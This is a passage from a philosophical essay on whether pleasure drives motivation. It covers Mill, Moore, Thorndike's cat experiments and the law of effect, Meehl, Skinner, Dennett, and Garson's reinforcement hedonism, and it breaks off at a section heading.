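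Mill's account still differs from one in which pleasure stamps in behaviour directly. On his view, pleasure gives the learner a reason to repeat the action, and repeating it forms the habit. His account therefore starts with someone who acts for pleasure, whereas stamping in could start with an accidental movement.

### The man who recoils

Mill had broken with Bentham's view of motivation well before he wrote either book. In *Remarks on Bentham's Philosophy* (1833), he said he could accept that pleasure and pain determine our actions, but he rejected as entirely false Bentham's further view that these are always pleasures and pains we expect as consequences.

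Mill's counterexample is a man tempted to commit a crime. Fear of punishment or remorse might stop him, and then Bentham's description would be more or less correct. But he may instead find the thought of the act so painful that he cannot dwell on it long enough to be able to commit it. The pain that stops him then comes before the act, rather than being a consequence he expects from it. Mill thought this happens at least as often as the first case. He added that only someone who recoils in this way is really virtuous, since a man who has to weigh the consequences is already in danger of giving in.

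Mill's man is not afraid of anything that will happen afterwards, unlike the person in Bentham's example of the fire, whose uneasiness came from the burning he feared. Bentham might have answered that Mill's man turns away to be rid of the painful thought, so relief is his aim. Mill would reply that an aim is something a person adopts means to reach, and this man has not considered any means. He shrinks from the crime much as one pulls a hand away from something slimy. Mill concluded that conduct sometimes comes from an "interest", a deliberate and conscious aim, and sometimes from an "impulse", a feeling with no further end.

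The example is convincing against the claim that foreseen pain explains every refusal, but it does not show that earlier pain played no part in the man's refusal. Mill would have said that the man's upbringing taught him to associate crime with suffering. He also objected to Bentham's attempt to list human motives, because association can make anything an object of desire or dislike. Bentham's list included sympathy but left out conscience. Mill thought Hartley had done better by keeping the moral feelings in his system while holding that association produces all of them.

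### Which hedonism did Mill hold?

Mill's critics have mostly read him as a hedonist of the future who made concessions inconsistent with that view. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accused him of open contradiction. Mill had defined happiness, in an earlier chapter of *Utilitarianism*, as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore thought it "contemptible nonsense" to suggest that a miser's actual coins could be part of happiness in this sense, since coins are pieces of metal and pleasures are feelings. He thought Mill had admitted that people want money for itself, then tried to save his theory by pretending that a means to an end is the same as a part of it.

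Sidgwick had been gentler about the same problem, putting it down to loose phrasing that he thought forgivable in a book for a wide public. In the same passage Mill calls such things "sources" of happiness and pleasure, and Sidgwick took this to be what he really meant. On this reading, Mill was contrasting a man who values money only for what it buys with a miser who gets pleasure just from knowing he has it.

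This removes the absurdity about coins but creates a problem for Mill. If money is a source of pleasure for the miser, he may still want it as a means, though to the pleasure of having it rather than the pleasures of spending it. Money would then be no more an end for him than it was for the young clerk, and his case would not count against hedonism of the future. Sidgwick did read Mill as claiming that people always aim at their own pleasant feelings.

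John Skorupski, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill, John Stuart (1806–73)* (2005), instead reads Mill as saying that people want a thing for itself because they think of it as enjoyable, but that they want the thing and not pleasure as such. A generous person takes pleasure in the prospect of giving, but she is not looking forward to pleasure, and her wish to give does not come from a wish for pleasure. Giving is part of her happiness in the sense that it is one of the things she enjoys for their own sake.

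Brink goes further and denies that Mill was a psychological hedonist. He points to Mill's statement that people can want virtue disinterestedly, and to a note in which Mill corrected his father. James Mill had said that another person's pleasures affect us only through association with our own. His son agreed that the pleasure we take in a friend's pleasure is our own feeling, but he called it a mistake to suppose that we consciously refer it to ourselves. Brink also suggests that when Mill calls virtue part of happiness, he may mean the general happiness and not the agent's own. This is hard to reconcile with the text, where Mill says that people who love virtue desire it as part of *their* happiness, and that money becomes an ingredient of the *individual's* idea of happiness.

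Sidgwick and Skorupski would expect different behaviour from a miser who was offered a perfect and permanent illusion of still having his fortune in exchange for the fortune itself. He would enjoy counting it just as much as before. If he wants the pleasure of feeling rich, he loses nothing by accepting, but if he wants the money, he should refuse. Mill did not discuss such a case, but he said that people come to desire money "in and for itself", which fits refusal better.

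Moore himself drew a distinction that helps make sense of Mill. He was willing to grant that pleasure is always among the causes of desire, though he could not vouch for it, but he denied that pleasure is always the object of desire. When he wants a glass of port, the idea of drinking it gives him pleasure now, and this pleasure helps to produce the desire. But the object of his desire is the wine, which he does not yet have. Moore followed the philosopher F. H. Bradley in separating a pleasant thought from the thought of a pleasure, and he blamed psychological hedonism on confusing the two.

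He also argued that he could not desire pleasure alone, since that desire might lead him to wormwood as easily as to wine. This argument is weaker, because a hedonist can reply that the drinker wants pleasure, believes that wine will give it to him and wormwood will not, and therefore wants the wine as a means. The drinker has to think of the wine to reach for it, but it does not follow that he wants it for its own sake.

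Moore accused Mill of confusing a pleasant thought with the thought of a pleasure, and cited as proof Mill's statement that people desire a thing in proportion as the *idea* of it is pleasant. But one can read this statement in Mill's favour, because a pleasant idea of a thing is what Moore called a pleasant thought, and the thing itself can be what the person wants. Mill had also drawn much the same distinction seventy years before Moore's charge, when he separated the pain of thinking about a crime from the thought of a pain to come.

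On this reading, Mill applied a different form of hedonism to each part of the process. Earlier pleasures cause the miser's desire for money, which is close to hedonism of the past. While the desire lasts, he finds the idea of money pleasant, which is hedonism of the present. The object of his desire is money. If the desire hardens into a purpose, he may go on hoarding even when neither money nor the idea of it gives him pleasure. Hedonism of the future is true of the young clerk and of many ordinary choices, but not of everyone all the time.

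Some of Mill's sentences don't fit this reading. He writes that a person desires money because he is happy to have it "or thinks he would be", which sounds like a forecast. He also defines happiness as pleasure and then says flatly that people desire nothing but happiness. He may never have had one settled view. Whether to call him a psychological hedonist depends mostly on which meaning of "ultimately" is intended. He believed that will originally comes entirely from desire and that desire always involves pleasure or pain, so he thought pleasure and pain were the first causes of all motivation, though not always a person's final reason.

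### Allport's functional autonomy

A century after Mill's essay on Bentham, the Harvard psychologist Gordon Allport defended a similar idea in *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937). He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but then operate independently of them, so the tie between them is only historical. He opposed theories that trace every adult motive to a few permanent sources, such as McDougall's inborn impulses or the drives that Freud described.

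One of Allport's examples is a former sailor who longs for the sea. He may have first come to love it while struggling to earn a living, when it provided his food and wages. He is now a rich banker and no longer needs it for either, but he longs for it as much as ever, or more. Allport also mentioned the miser. Brink uses nearly the same term for Mill's version, writing that the miser's desire acquires "psychological autonomy" and can then conflict with the concern for pleasure it came from.

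Allport's claim is broader than Mill's in one way, because the original motive need not have been a desire for pleasure and could have been hunger or fear. But Allport's term describes the change without explaining why it happens to some motives and not to others. Most means remain means. People who have taken the same train to work for thirty years, for example, do not usually miss it when they retire. Mill could at least say that money becomes an end because people connect it with so many pleasures.

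It is also hard to tell when a motive has become autonomous. The banker no longer needs the sea for his living, but he may enjoy the salt air and the company of other sailors, and he might lose interest if he stopped enjoying them. In that case a new pleasure has replaced the old one, and his motive poses no problem for hedonism. Mill's drinker is harder for a hedonist to explain, because he keeps drinking after he has stopped enjoying it and perhaps no longer expects pleasure from it.

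## The law of effect and pleasure that strengthens what came before it

In Mill's account of habit, a person first does something for pleasure and may later do it whether or not it brings pleasure. His contemporaries Herbert Spencer, an English philosopher, and Alexander Bain, a Scottish friend of Mill's, described a kind of learning that doesn't have to begin with the pursuit of pleasure. An animal makes a movement without aiming at any particular result, the movement happens to bring pleasure, and the pleasure makes the movement easier to repeat.

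### Spencer and Bain on lucky movements

Spencer assumed that natural selection had matched pleasure with what benefits a species and pain with what injures it. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, sets out how he thought an animal could then learn:

1. In a new situation, nervous energy spreads diffusely through the animal and it moves in varied, more or less random ways.
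2. One of these movements happens to succeed, for example by getting food.
3. Pleasant sensations follow at once, along with a large discharge of nervous energy to the organs now at work, such as those the animal eats with.
4. The discharge makes the nervous channels of the successful movement more permeable.
5. When the situation comes round again, the energy runs down those channels instead of spreading, and each repetition opens them further.

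Bain's version was similar, except that he thought pleasure raises an animal's vital energy while pain lowers it and blocks movement. He also thought that after a few repetitions the pleasure, or just the idea of it, would call up the successful movement, whereas in Spencer's theory the situation only has to recur. Bain's theory therefore mixes hedonism of the past with hedonism of the future, since an animal moved by the idea of a pleasure it is not yet feeling comes close to acting for a pleasure it foresees.

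Neither man had good evidence for the physiology. Postman points out that intense pain often goes with more nervous activity, not less. He suggests that writers in this tradition supplied physical mechanisms because they were uneasy about saying that a feeling could move a muscle. The assumption of random movement is also doubtful, since an animal with a problem to solve rarely moves completely at random. But the theory only requires that the animal try several things, one of which works.

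The American psychologist William James argued that feelings must have effects because pleasure tends to accompany what is beneficial. If feelings did nothing, he thought, there would be no reason why burning should not be delightful and breathing agony. This is a good reason to think that pleasure affects behaviour, but it does not support hedonism of the past over hedonism of the future. Natural selection would also have favoured a match between pleasure and benefit if animals acted to get pleasure they expected.

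### Cats in boxes

Thorndike tested the idea in his doctoral research of 1898, which Hearst (1999), in *After the Puzzle Boxes*, describes as the first deliberate and extended use of experiments to study animal learning. Thorndike distrusted the usual evidence, which was mostly stories about clever pets. He complained that nobody writes to a scientific magazine about the many dogs that get lost, but a dog that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers soon becomes a famous anecdote.

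Thorndike shut hungry young cats, one at a time, in wooden boxes about 20 inches long, 15 wide and 12 high, with food outside where they could see it. Each box had a door that opened if the cat did something simple, such as pulling a loop of wire, turning a button or pressing a lever. He timed the escape, let the cat eat and put it back in. If a cat had not got out after a certain time, often ten or fifteen minutes, he took it out without feeding it.

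Most of the cats fought to get out. They tried to squeeze through the gaps, bit the bars and clawed at anything loose, and paid little attention to the food. Sooner or later a paw caught the loop. Cat No. 12 had 24 trials in a box with a loop hanging at the front. Its first six escapes took 160, 30, 90, 60, 15 and 28 seconds, and its last six took 5, 10, 8, 6, 6 and 7. By then it had stopped the useless clawing and squeezing, and went for the loop almost as soon as it was in the box.

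Thorndike took the gradual decline in these times as evidence that the cats did not reason their way out, because a cat that understood what the loop does should escape quickly from then on. His inference is plausible for No. 12, which took 30 seconds on its second trial and 90 on its third. It is less clear for the easiest boxes, where some cats needed only a trial or two. A cat might also understand a stiff latch and still be clumsy with it.

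In another box, Thorndike opened the door himself whenever the cat licked itself or, for some cats, scratched itself. The cats learned this too, although nothing about licking could suggest to them that it opens doors. Over many trials the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head with the tongue out, and Thorndike said he did not know why.

Thorndike also wanted to know what was in the cat's mind. The usual view, which he attributed to the British psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, was that seeing the loop reminds the cat of pulling it and of the fish that followed, so the cat pulls it again. Thorndike tested this view in two ways.

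In the first, he pushed three cats into a box through its door, and each time they let themselves out and ate. They eventually began going back in by themselves, on the 18th, 26th and 37th trials. He dropped three other cats into the box through a hole in the top. These cats had just as much chance to connect being in the box with getting fish, but they never went in by themselves in 50, 60 and 75 trials. Thorndike concluded that the thought of being in the box did not make any of the cats go in. The first three had learned an impulse to crawl through the door, which the others had had no chance to learn.

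In the second test, Thorndike moved an animal's paw to make the right movement, then let the animal go out and eat. He did this 141 times with one cat in a box that had a thumb latch. During the training he also left the cat alone for a total of 110 minutes, and it never worked the latch. He concluded that an animal has to make the movement itself, because it connects the situation with an impulse, not an idea.

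The first test is less decisive than Thorndike thought. He used only six cats, and a cat that had only ever left by the door might want to be in the box without realising that the door is also a way in. It might also have disliked being dropped. But another kitten's behaviour supports his reading. Thorndike had mostly dropped it in from above, with a few trials through the door. After eating, it would run up into the doorway, turn round, dash out and look for fish. Thorndike noted that it did this without going into the box. This is what one would expect if the fish had strengthened the movement of rushing out, and a kitten with a clear idea of how to get fish would hardly do it.

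### A law that mentions no aim

According to Hearst, Thorndike first used the name "law of effect" in print in 1905. The 1911 version of the law covers several responses that an animal makes to the same situation. If satisfaction accompanies or closely follows a response, that response will, "other things being equal", become more firmly connected with the situation, and so be more likely when the situation recurs. Discomfort weakens the connection in the same way. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the change.

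The law relates a situation, a response and what came just after the response. It does not require the animal to want, expect or remember the satisfaction. Hearst thinks psychologists often miss that, for Thorndike, the satisfaction is not even part of what the animal learns. It acts like a catalyst, which helps two chemicals combine without becoming part of the product. The cat forms a bond between the inside of the box and clawing at the loop, and the fish it gets as a reward is not part of that bond. Hearst writes that, loosely speaking, the animal comes to "feel like" making the response.

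The law of effect does not mention aims, but it is compatible with animals having them. Thorndike went further and argued that this law and a "law of exercise", by which repetition also strengthens a connection, account for all learning, in humans as well as cats. In his 1912 presidential address to the American Psychological Association, he ridiculed the belief that the idea of an act can produce the act, and compared it to magic.

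Thorndike also argued that repetition, on which the older associationists had relied heavily, could not explain learning by itself. Suppose an animal has three responses, only one of which opens the door, and tries them in random order until the door opens. If it makes each response once before going on to the next, it makes the successful response in every trial and each of the others in half of the trials. Repetition alone would then favour the successful response, because it occurs twice as often as either failure.

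But animals usually repeat a useless movement several times before they change to another. If they make it six times, each useless response occurs three times per trial on average (six times in half the trials), while the successful one still occurs once. If repetition alone strengthened responses, the animal would get worse with practice and eventually fail. Something about the result must therefore favour the successful response.

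Later Thorndike found that repetition did less than he had supposed. He asked blindfolded people to draw hundreds of four-inch lines without telling them how they were doing. The lengths they drew most often at the start did not become more frequent, and their drawing did not generally become more uniform. People improved only when he told them how long each line was. Around the same time he dropped the second half of the law of effect, because telling people "wrong" seemed to do little to discourage an answer, and briefly confining chicks in a small compartment after they entered an alley did little to discourage them from entering it again. Hearst is sceptical of the chick result because Thorndike compared half a minute of confinement with a whole minute of food, freedom and company, and did not count the trials on which a chick he had just punished refused to enter any alley.

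Thorndike's experiments on unconscious learning bear most directly on aims. He asked people to say which of two cards had the longer lines. The lines were equal, and he said "right" whenever the chosen card had a small inkblot on it. He left anyone who noticed this out of the results. The rest insisted that they were judging length, but they chose the card with the inkblot more and more often. They presumably aimed to be right, but not to pick inkblots. If the result holds, reward can shift a person's choices toward something she was not aiming at. Psychologists now seriously question the result, because people may notice a pattern without reporting it.

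### Effect and affect

In his early report, Thorndike wrote that "the resulting pleasure" stamps in the successful impulse, so McDougall had some reason to read him as a hedonist of the past. By 1911, Thorndike had defined satisfaction only in terms of behaviour. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach and keep. An annoying state is one that it commonly avoids or leaves.

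Psychologists use the word "affect" for feeling, and Postman writes that Thorndike's law was one "of effect, not affect". Spencer and Bain had openly attributed changes in behavior to pleasure and pain. On Thorndike's definition, the law could apply to a creature that felt nothing, as long as it approached some things and backed away from others. The law is therefore a form of hedonism of the past only if satisfiers are also pleasures. They often are, as a piece of fish seems to be for a hungry cat, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

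The definition did not require Thorndike to grant that animals have aims, even though an animal that does things to reach a state appears to be aiming at it. A newborn turns its head toward a touch on the cheek and begins to suck. These actions get it milk and keep the milk coming, but an inborn reflex is enough to explain them.

Thorndike distinguished satisfaction from benefit as well as from feeling. He listed overeating and drunkenness among the most powerful satisfiers of human beings. To explain this, he guessed that a nerve cell keeps the connections that favour its own life processes at the moment and weakens the others. "The learning of an animal is an instinct of its neurones," he wrote. A drug may therefore suit a man's cells even if it ruins him. If this were right, learning would not depend on foresight by either the cells or the man.

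### How a result could act on a response that is over

Critics objected that the law gets causes and effects in the wrong order. The cat claws the loop, the door opens, and the cat eats. The clawing is over by the time the cat tastes the fish, so the fish, they argued, cannot affect it.

Thorndike replied that nervous activity during the response leaves a trace that is still there when the reward arrives, and that the reward acts on this trace. The American psychologist Clark Hull later made a similar assumption, that the nervous impulse from a stimulus continues for a short while after the stimulus has gone. On this account, the trace and the reward jointly change what the animal will do next time, so nothing acts backwards in time.

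Thorndike expected that a cat would quickly learn to turn a button if this opened the door after one second, but would almost certainly never learn if the door took 500 seconds to open. A trace that fades would explain this. People can learn after much longer delays, as when someone works out on Tuesday which of Monday's oysters made him ill, but this requires thinking back, which a theory of traces alone does not explain.

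Troland proposed a neural mechanism, which he called "retroflex" action, to explain how the consequences of a response could affect what came before them. A response changes something in the animal's surroundings or body, and the senses detect the change. He held that some sensory channels signal conditions that are generally good for the species and others signal harmful ones. Signals of good conditions increase the conductance of the brain pathways that have just been active, and signals of harmful conditions reduce it. He took the pleasantness of an experience to correspond to how fast conductance is rising, which would make pleasure the conscious side of the strengthening rather than a separate cause of it. The animal does not need to imagine a future pleasure at any stage. Postman lists "retroflex circuits" among several proposed mechanisms that he calls neither right nor wrong, since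 nobody could yet test them.

H. L. Hollingworth gave a more radical answer, denying that pain affects the burned child's earlier movement. In his account, the child now sees the flame with fear rather than curiosity. This solves the puzzle about time, but it also changes the theory. The child pulls back because of what he feels on seeing the flame, which in McDougall's terms is hedonism of the present. The past burn explains only why he has that feeling. Postman thought too little was known about the brain to decide between the two accounts. Under either account, an experimenter can observe the effect only on the next occasion, so the objection gives no reason to doubt that rewards change later behaviour.

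### Meehl's Martian

The other well-known objection is that the law is circular. If the only way to tell that something satisfies an animal is to see that it strengthens behaviour, it seems empty to say that satisfiers strengthen behaviour. In Postman's caricature of the law, an animal "does what it does because it does it". He thought this was probably not entirely fair, but he complained that Thorndike had not seriously tried to find out whether his rewards were satisfying outside learning experiments.

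The psychologist Paul Meehl answered him in 1950 in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*. Meehl imagines a clever Martian who has never felt a need or a satisfaction and who watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but later it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens only when the rat turns right. The rat twists its body to the right, gets nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, ends up in a box with knots in the wood, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds.

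The Martian then changes these one at a time. Repainting the wall or turning the maze round has little effect. If he removes the seeds without replacing them, no preference develops. He also finds that the seeds work only if the rat has not eaten recently. So far, his findings cover only one food and one turn in one maze.

Meehl next tries the seeds in other situations and finds that he can use them to get rats to pull chains, press levers and roll marbles. He calls a reinforcer "trans-situational" if it will strengthen any response the animal can learn. His Weak Law of Effect is the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational. The Strong Law is the further claim that whenever learning makes a response stronger, a trans-situational reinforcer must have been involved.

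Neither law is true by definition. The maze shows that sunflower seeds are a reinforcer, but the lever experiment could still have turned out differently. Meehl gives an apparent exception. He doubts anyone could train a famished cat to pick up raw liver, drop it in a box across the room and come back for a food reward. He attributes this to the cat's overwhelming tendency to eat the liver, and he thinks one can usually identify such a competing response. This seems right, provided one looks for evidence of the competing response rather than assuming it whenever the training fails.

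The Strong Law is more open to abuse. When an animal appears to learn without a reward, defenders of the law look for a hidden one. Meehl sees no harm in this as long as they can point to something that followed the response and show from other evidence that it is a reinforcer. The law could still be false, and Edward Tolman and his colleagues had already argued from experiments that it was.

Meehl answered the charge of circularity, but his answer moves the law further from hedonism. His Martian never asks what the rat feels. Meehl considered defining reinforcers by pleasure and dismissed the idea because people are often unaware of their motives and nobody can ask a rat. To get from his law to hedonism of the past, someone would have to show separately that the things that pass his test are pleasant. The Martian also doesn't ask what the rat wants. The Weak Law would hold whether the seeds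 strengthened the lever-pressing directly or the rat learned that the lever brings seeds and now wants some.

### Skinner on purpose

B. F. Skinner, the most influential American behaviourist, thought it was a mistake to ask what the rat is after. In *Science and Human Behavior* (1953), he proposed that instead of saying a man behaves because of the consequences that are going to follow, we say he behaves because of the consequences that "have followed similar behavior in the past" (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016, *Science and Human Behavior, Chapter 5*). Skinner identified this with the law of effect.

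Skinner saw no need for Thorndike's satisfactions. *Cumulative Record. Chapter 7* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022) quotes him as writing that the law of effect "is no theory" and just specifies a way to change the probability of a response. According to the Foundation's *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society. Chapter 2*, he thought that philosophies of hedonism had foreshadowed the law.

Skinner explained purpose by a person's history. If a man says he is looking for his glasses, Skinner took him to mean something like that he has lost them, will stop what he is doing when he finds them, and has found them before by doing this sort of thing. Purpose seems to point to the future, as Skinner (1989) put it, but the future cannot act now, so only past consequences can have shaped what the man does.

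This repeats Troland's argument and has the same gap, since the man's thought of finding his glasses already exists while he is looking for them. Skinner would have asked where the thought came from, and it may well have come from the man's history. But it can still be one of the causes of what he does.

Skinner also compared learning with evolution. Reflexes evolve because they help a species survive, and learned behaviour grows strong because of its consequences in one individual's life. In a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from the same chapter, he said that one can reject final causes in the same way in both cases. The comparison shows that behaviour can look purposeful when nothing foresaw the result. The blink reflex, for example, protects the eye, though no one planned it. But the comparison doesn't show that the man with the glasses lacks foresight, because people,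 unlike natural selection, seem able to think about what will happen next.

The word "similar" raises a further difficulty. Suppose a woman hears on the radio that there will be no trains tomorrow and borrows her brother's bicycle tonight. She has never borrowed a bicycle before, and perhaps none of her earlier actions involved similar movements. One could say that she has often made arrangements to get to work, and that these worked. But those arrangements are similar to this one because they were all *for* getting to work, so Skinner's description of her past still contains the aim he wanted to replace. He might say that she has learned to follow a certain kind of advice. That could be part of the explanation, but nobody on the radio advised her to borrow a bicycle.

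### Dennett and selection inside the head

In *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the principle behind the law but gave up Skinner's restriction to behaviour that others can observe. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, counts the paper among his favourites by Dennett. Dennett argues in the paper that whenever something becomes better adapted, there must be an underlying process that generates variations and tests them. Natural selection and the learning Thorndike described are both processes of this kind. Dennett thought psychologists kept coming back to the law because an explanation of intelligence must not take intelligence for granted, as a theory does if it explains a clever choice by a clever chooser inside the head.

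In the 1990s Dennett arranged the idea as a tower. A Darwinian creature, on the bottom floor, can adapt only by natural selection over generations. A Skinnerian creature also tries things out during its life and keeps what works. A Popperian creature, named after the philosopher of science Karl Popper, can test an action without performing it, and so discards many bad ones safely. A Gregorian creature, on the top floor, uses language and other social tools to benefit from what others have tried.

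Consider a hiker who comes to a stream. She thinks of jumping, pictures the wet rock on the far side and gives up the idea. She thinks of wading, and remembers how cold the water was this morning. Then she thinks of the bridge a mile back, and goes there. She has tried out three options and performed one. In place of the real stream, something in her, which Dennett called an inner environment, supplied the results. Evolution may have fixed some of its verdicts and she may have learned others, but either way this is faster and safer than finding out by falling in. Dennett compared it to the way artificial intelligence programs of the time generated possible solutions and checked them against criteria. (Thorndike's law also has more direct descendants in machine learning.)

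If Dennett is right, we can accept the law of effect and still explain actions by their aims. The hiker walks to the bridge because she foresees that it will get her across dry, even though selection may have produced every mechanism that lets her foresee this. Skinner treated the history of reinforcement as a replacement for purpose, whereas Dennett thinks a history of selection helps explain how there can be purposes at all.

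The hiker's aim is still an open question, because it depends on what her inner test is for. If she rejects an option because she expects it to be unpleasant, hedonism of the future describes her. If she rejects it because picturing it makes her shiver now, hedonism of the present does. If she has a sick child on the other side and is looking for the fastest safe way across, the test may have nothing to do with her own pleasure. All three cases follow the same generate-and-test pattern.

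The hiker's test may also not be an example of the law of effect at all. Thorndike's law concerns what an animal becomes more likely to do next time, whereas the hiker's test decides what she does this time and may leave no lasting change in her. Godfrey-Smith similarly says that learning from reward and punishment has to alter an animal's dispositions for future situations, so pulling back from a shock or staying near something good is not enough. Dennett can fairly say that both processes involve variation and selection, but it does not follow that reinforcement, in Thorndike's sense, brings foresight with it.

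Godfrey-Smith adds a floor to the tower for what he calls Humean creatures, after the philosopher David Hume. They can learn that one event predicts another without having to try anything, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell comes before food. He draws on a 2013 review of learning in invertebrates to note that this ability is extremely widespread, present even in a nematode worm with 302 neurons. Researchers have found learning by reward and punishment in fewer kinds of animals, and as far as the review shows, all of them can also learn by prediction. He does not insist on this, because it is hard to show that a species cannot learn in a certain way.

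The distinction is also hard to draw in a particular experiment. Godfrey-Smith cites the neurobiologist Björn Brembs, who thinks most cases of associative learning can be described either way. When an animal repeats a movement that brought food, the food may have strengthened the movement, or the animal may have learned that the experience of making the movement predicts food. Thorndike's escape times fit both descriptions. If the second is correct, his cats did learn to expect fish after clawing at the loop. They might still have clawed at it out of habit, because an animal can expect a result without acting in order to get it.

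## The view that pleasure selects desires without being their object

Thorndike thought that satisfaction strengthens the connection between a situation and a response. Garson thinks that pleasure acts on desires in a similar way. In his theory, which he calls "reinforcement hedonism", a person's ultimate desires, whatever they are for, last only because they are associated with pleasure. (He uses "pleasure" as shorthand for pleasure or the avoidance of pain.) He contrasts this with inferential hedonism, the view that people want only their own pleasure for its own sake.

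Whereas inferential hedonism is a theory of what ultimate desires are about, reinforcement hedonism is a theory of what keeps them in place, and it allows them to be about anything. A man could want his sister to be well for her own sake, but according to Garson's theory, he would soon stop wanting this if the desire had no connection with pleasure.

### How pleasure could select a desire

Garson compares the process to natural selection. At any time a person has a pool of ultimate desires, some innate and some acquired. Desires associated with pleasure tend to last, and the others drop out. The comparison is loose, as he admits, because desires don't reproduce.

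The view does let Garson separate a desire's object from its function. On an account of functions that he takes from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait that lasted because it had some result has the function of producing that result. The brother's desire would then have the function of giving him pleasure, although all he wants is for his sister to be well. Sexual desire presumably has the function of producing children even in people who want none, so this is less odd than it sounds.

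Consider a woman who reads to hospital patients every Thursday because she wants them to be less lonely. Her desire is compatible with both theories, but they differ on what would end it. Suppose her doctor tells her that a new drug will stop her enjoying the visits, and she believes him. If she wanted to help the patients only because she expected pleasure from it, she should lose the desire at once, perhaps before she takes the first pill. According to reinforcement hedonism, the news alone changes nothing, and her desire should fade slowly over weeks of visits she doesn't enjoy.

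Now suppose the doctor says nothing. She blames her flat mood on the weather and keeps expecting to enjoy the next visit. Inferential hedonism predicts that she will go on wanting to help, because her belief has not changed. Reinforcement hedonism predicts that the desire will fade anyway.

The law of effect makes a different prediction again, because it concerns responses. It predicts that past pleasure will make her more likely to walk to the ward on Thursdays. A desire is not tied to a particular response. If the hospital closes the ward, she can write to the patients or complain to the management, although neither has ever brought her pleasure.

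This helps with Skinner's difficulty over the woman who borrowed a bicycle because there would be no trains. On Garson's theory, pleasure has strengthened her desire to get to work, or some other desire that this one serves. That desire combines with her new belief about the trains and leads her to do something she has never done before. But the theory takes for granted the beliefs, desires and reasoning that Skinner hoped to do without.

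It is less clear how pleasure selects the right desire. The woman at the hospital may also want to get out of the house and to see a nurse she likes, and a good visit satisfies all three desires. Garson requires only that satisfying a desire causes pleasure regularly, or at least often enough to matter. Visits on the nurse's days off might eventually help distinguish the desires, but he does not explain how the mind would keep track of which ones lead to pleasure when satisfied.

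### LaFollette's germ of truth

Garson credits the idea to a remark by the philosopher Hugh LaFollette. In *The Truth in Psychological Egoism*, LaFollette (1988) rejected egoism, the view that people act only to promote what they take to be their own self-interest. But he thought it contained some truth, in that people cut back on any activity, including moral activity, that does not ultimately satisfy them.

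Satisfaction can select desires without being anyone's motive. In LaFollette's example, a woman cooks a special meal to make her husband happy, and she is pleased when he enjoys it. She would have cooked it even if she had known that this time it would not directly satisfy her, whereas someone who cooked only to feel good would not have. LaFollette linked his thesis to the law of effect, quoting Dennett's claim that any adequate explanation of behaviour has to include that law.

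LaFollette's main example is a woman brought up on meat who likes it but gives it up because she now believes she ought to be a vegetarian. He predicts that she will fail unless she starts to find the new diet satisfying in itself, because the satisfaction of doing what she thinks right will probably not be enough. Habit usually makes the diet satisfying, since people come to enjoy almost anything they do for long enough, a claim he takes from the American philosopher John Dewey. If it doesn't, she will go back to meat and either feel guilty or persuade herself that the arguments for vegetarianism were bad.

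LaFollette's view nearly reverses Mill's account of habit. Mill thought that a person needs pleasure to start an activity but can later continue without it, as his moral hero does. LaFollette's vegetarian can start her diet without enjoying it but has to enjoy it to keep going. Each is probably right about some people. Many people give up diets they believe in, but some care for a bitter relative for ten years and never come to like it. LaFollette could reply that these carers would feel worse if they stopped. That may be so, but if escaping guilt counts as satisfaction, it is hard to think of any lasting activity that would be evidence against his view.

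LaFollette wrote about satisfaction in general and did not call his view a kind of hedonism. He also wrote about activities, whereas Garson writes about desires, and a person can have a desire for years without acting on it.

### Desires that nobody satisfies

A woman may want world peace all her life, and a monk may go on wanting sex, without either desire ever being satisfied. If a desire could bring pleasure only by being satisfied, Garson's theory would wrongly predict that both desires would disappear. So he adds that a person can also get pleasure from imagining that the desire is satisfied. For example, a father away from home enjoys picturing his children, and this helps maintain his desire to see them. Garson calls this a "virtual reinforcement scheme".

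The addition also allows people to want things they do not expect to enjoy. Someone may relish the thought of revenge while knowing that taking it would probably be unpleasant. Inferential hedonism has trouble explaining why this person wants revenge.

Pleasure in imagining something is a present pleasure, but Garson's claim is about its later effects, so his theory is not quite hedonism of the present. For Garson, the monk's daydream on Monday helps to explain why he still has the desire on Tuesday. A hedonist of the present would claim that the pleasant thought moves the monk while he is having it. If the thought suddenly stopped being pleasant, that motivation would vanish immediately, but on Garson's theory the desire should last for a while and then fade. In ordinary life one daydream could easily have both effects, so it would be difficult to tell which theory is right.

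In *Pleasure and Desire*, a summary of part of his 2025 book, the philosopher Peter Carruthers holds that a desire is a representation of an action or outcome with pleasure built into it. On his view, when a person imagines doing something, networks in her brain evaluate the outcome and respond with some pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of how she represents that option.

Carruthers's view is a hedonism of the present in the sense that a present feeling helps determine what a person does. But she does not have to believe that the option she chooses will bring her pleasure, according to the bookseller Akademika's description of his *Human Motives* (2024). Carruthers also thinks that pleasure represents its object as good, much as perception represents things as being a certain way. The object can be another person's recovery, so he accepts genuine altruism and motives of duty.

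If Carruthers is right, Garson's second way is nearly true by definition, because some pleasure at the thought of a desire's object would be part of the desire. Garson could still claim that each pleasant thought makes the next one more likely, but he would need evidence for that.

Grief is a harder case for Garson. A widower may spend twenty years wanting his wife back, though he will never have her back and it hurts him to picture her at the table. On Garson's view, a desire that is never satisfied and hurts to think about should be among the first to disappear. Picturing her may be pleasant for a moment before it hurts, but it is not obvious why the pleasure should count for more than the pain.

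Other philosophers have tied desire to reward without relying on felt pleasure. Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder hold, roughly, that people desire what they will ultimately find rewarding. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2025) proposes instead that people desire what they predict, in the right way, that they will find rewarding. This change is made partly because a reward arrives too late to produce the action that led to it. The revised theory is consistent with a man wanting to go on a cruise that he then hates. The prediction may well come from earlier rewards, but the theory is about what a desire is and doesn't explain what makes it last.

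### Ainslie's marketplace

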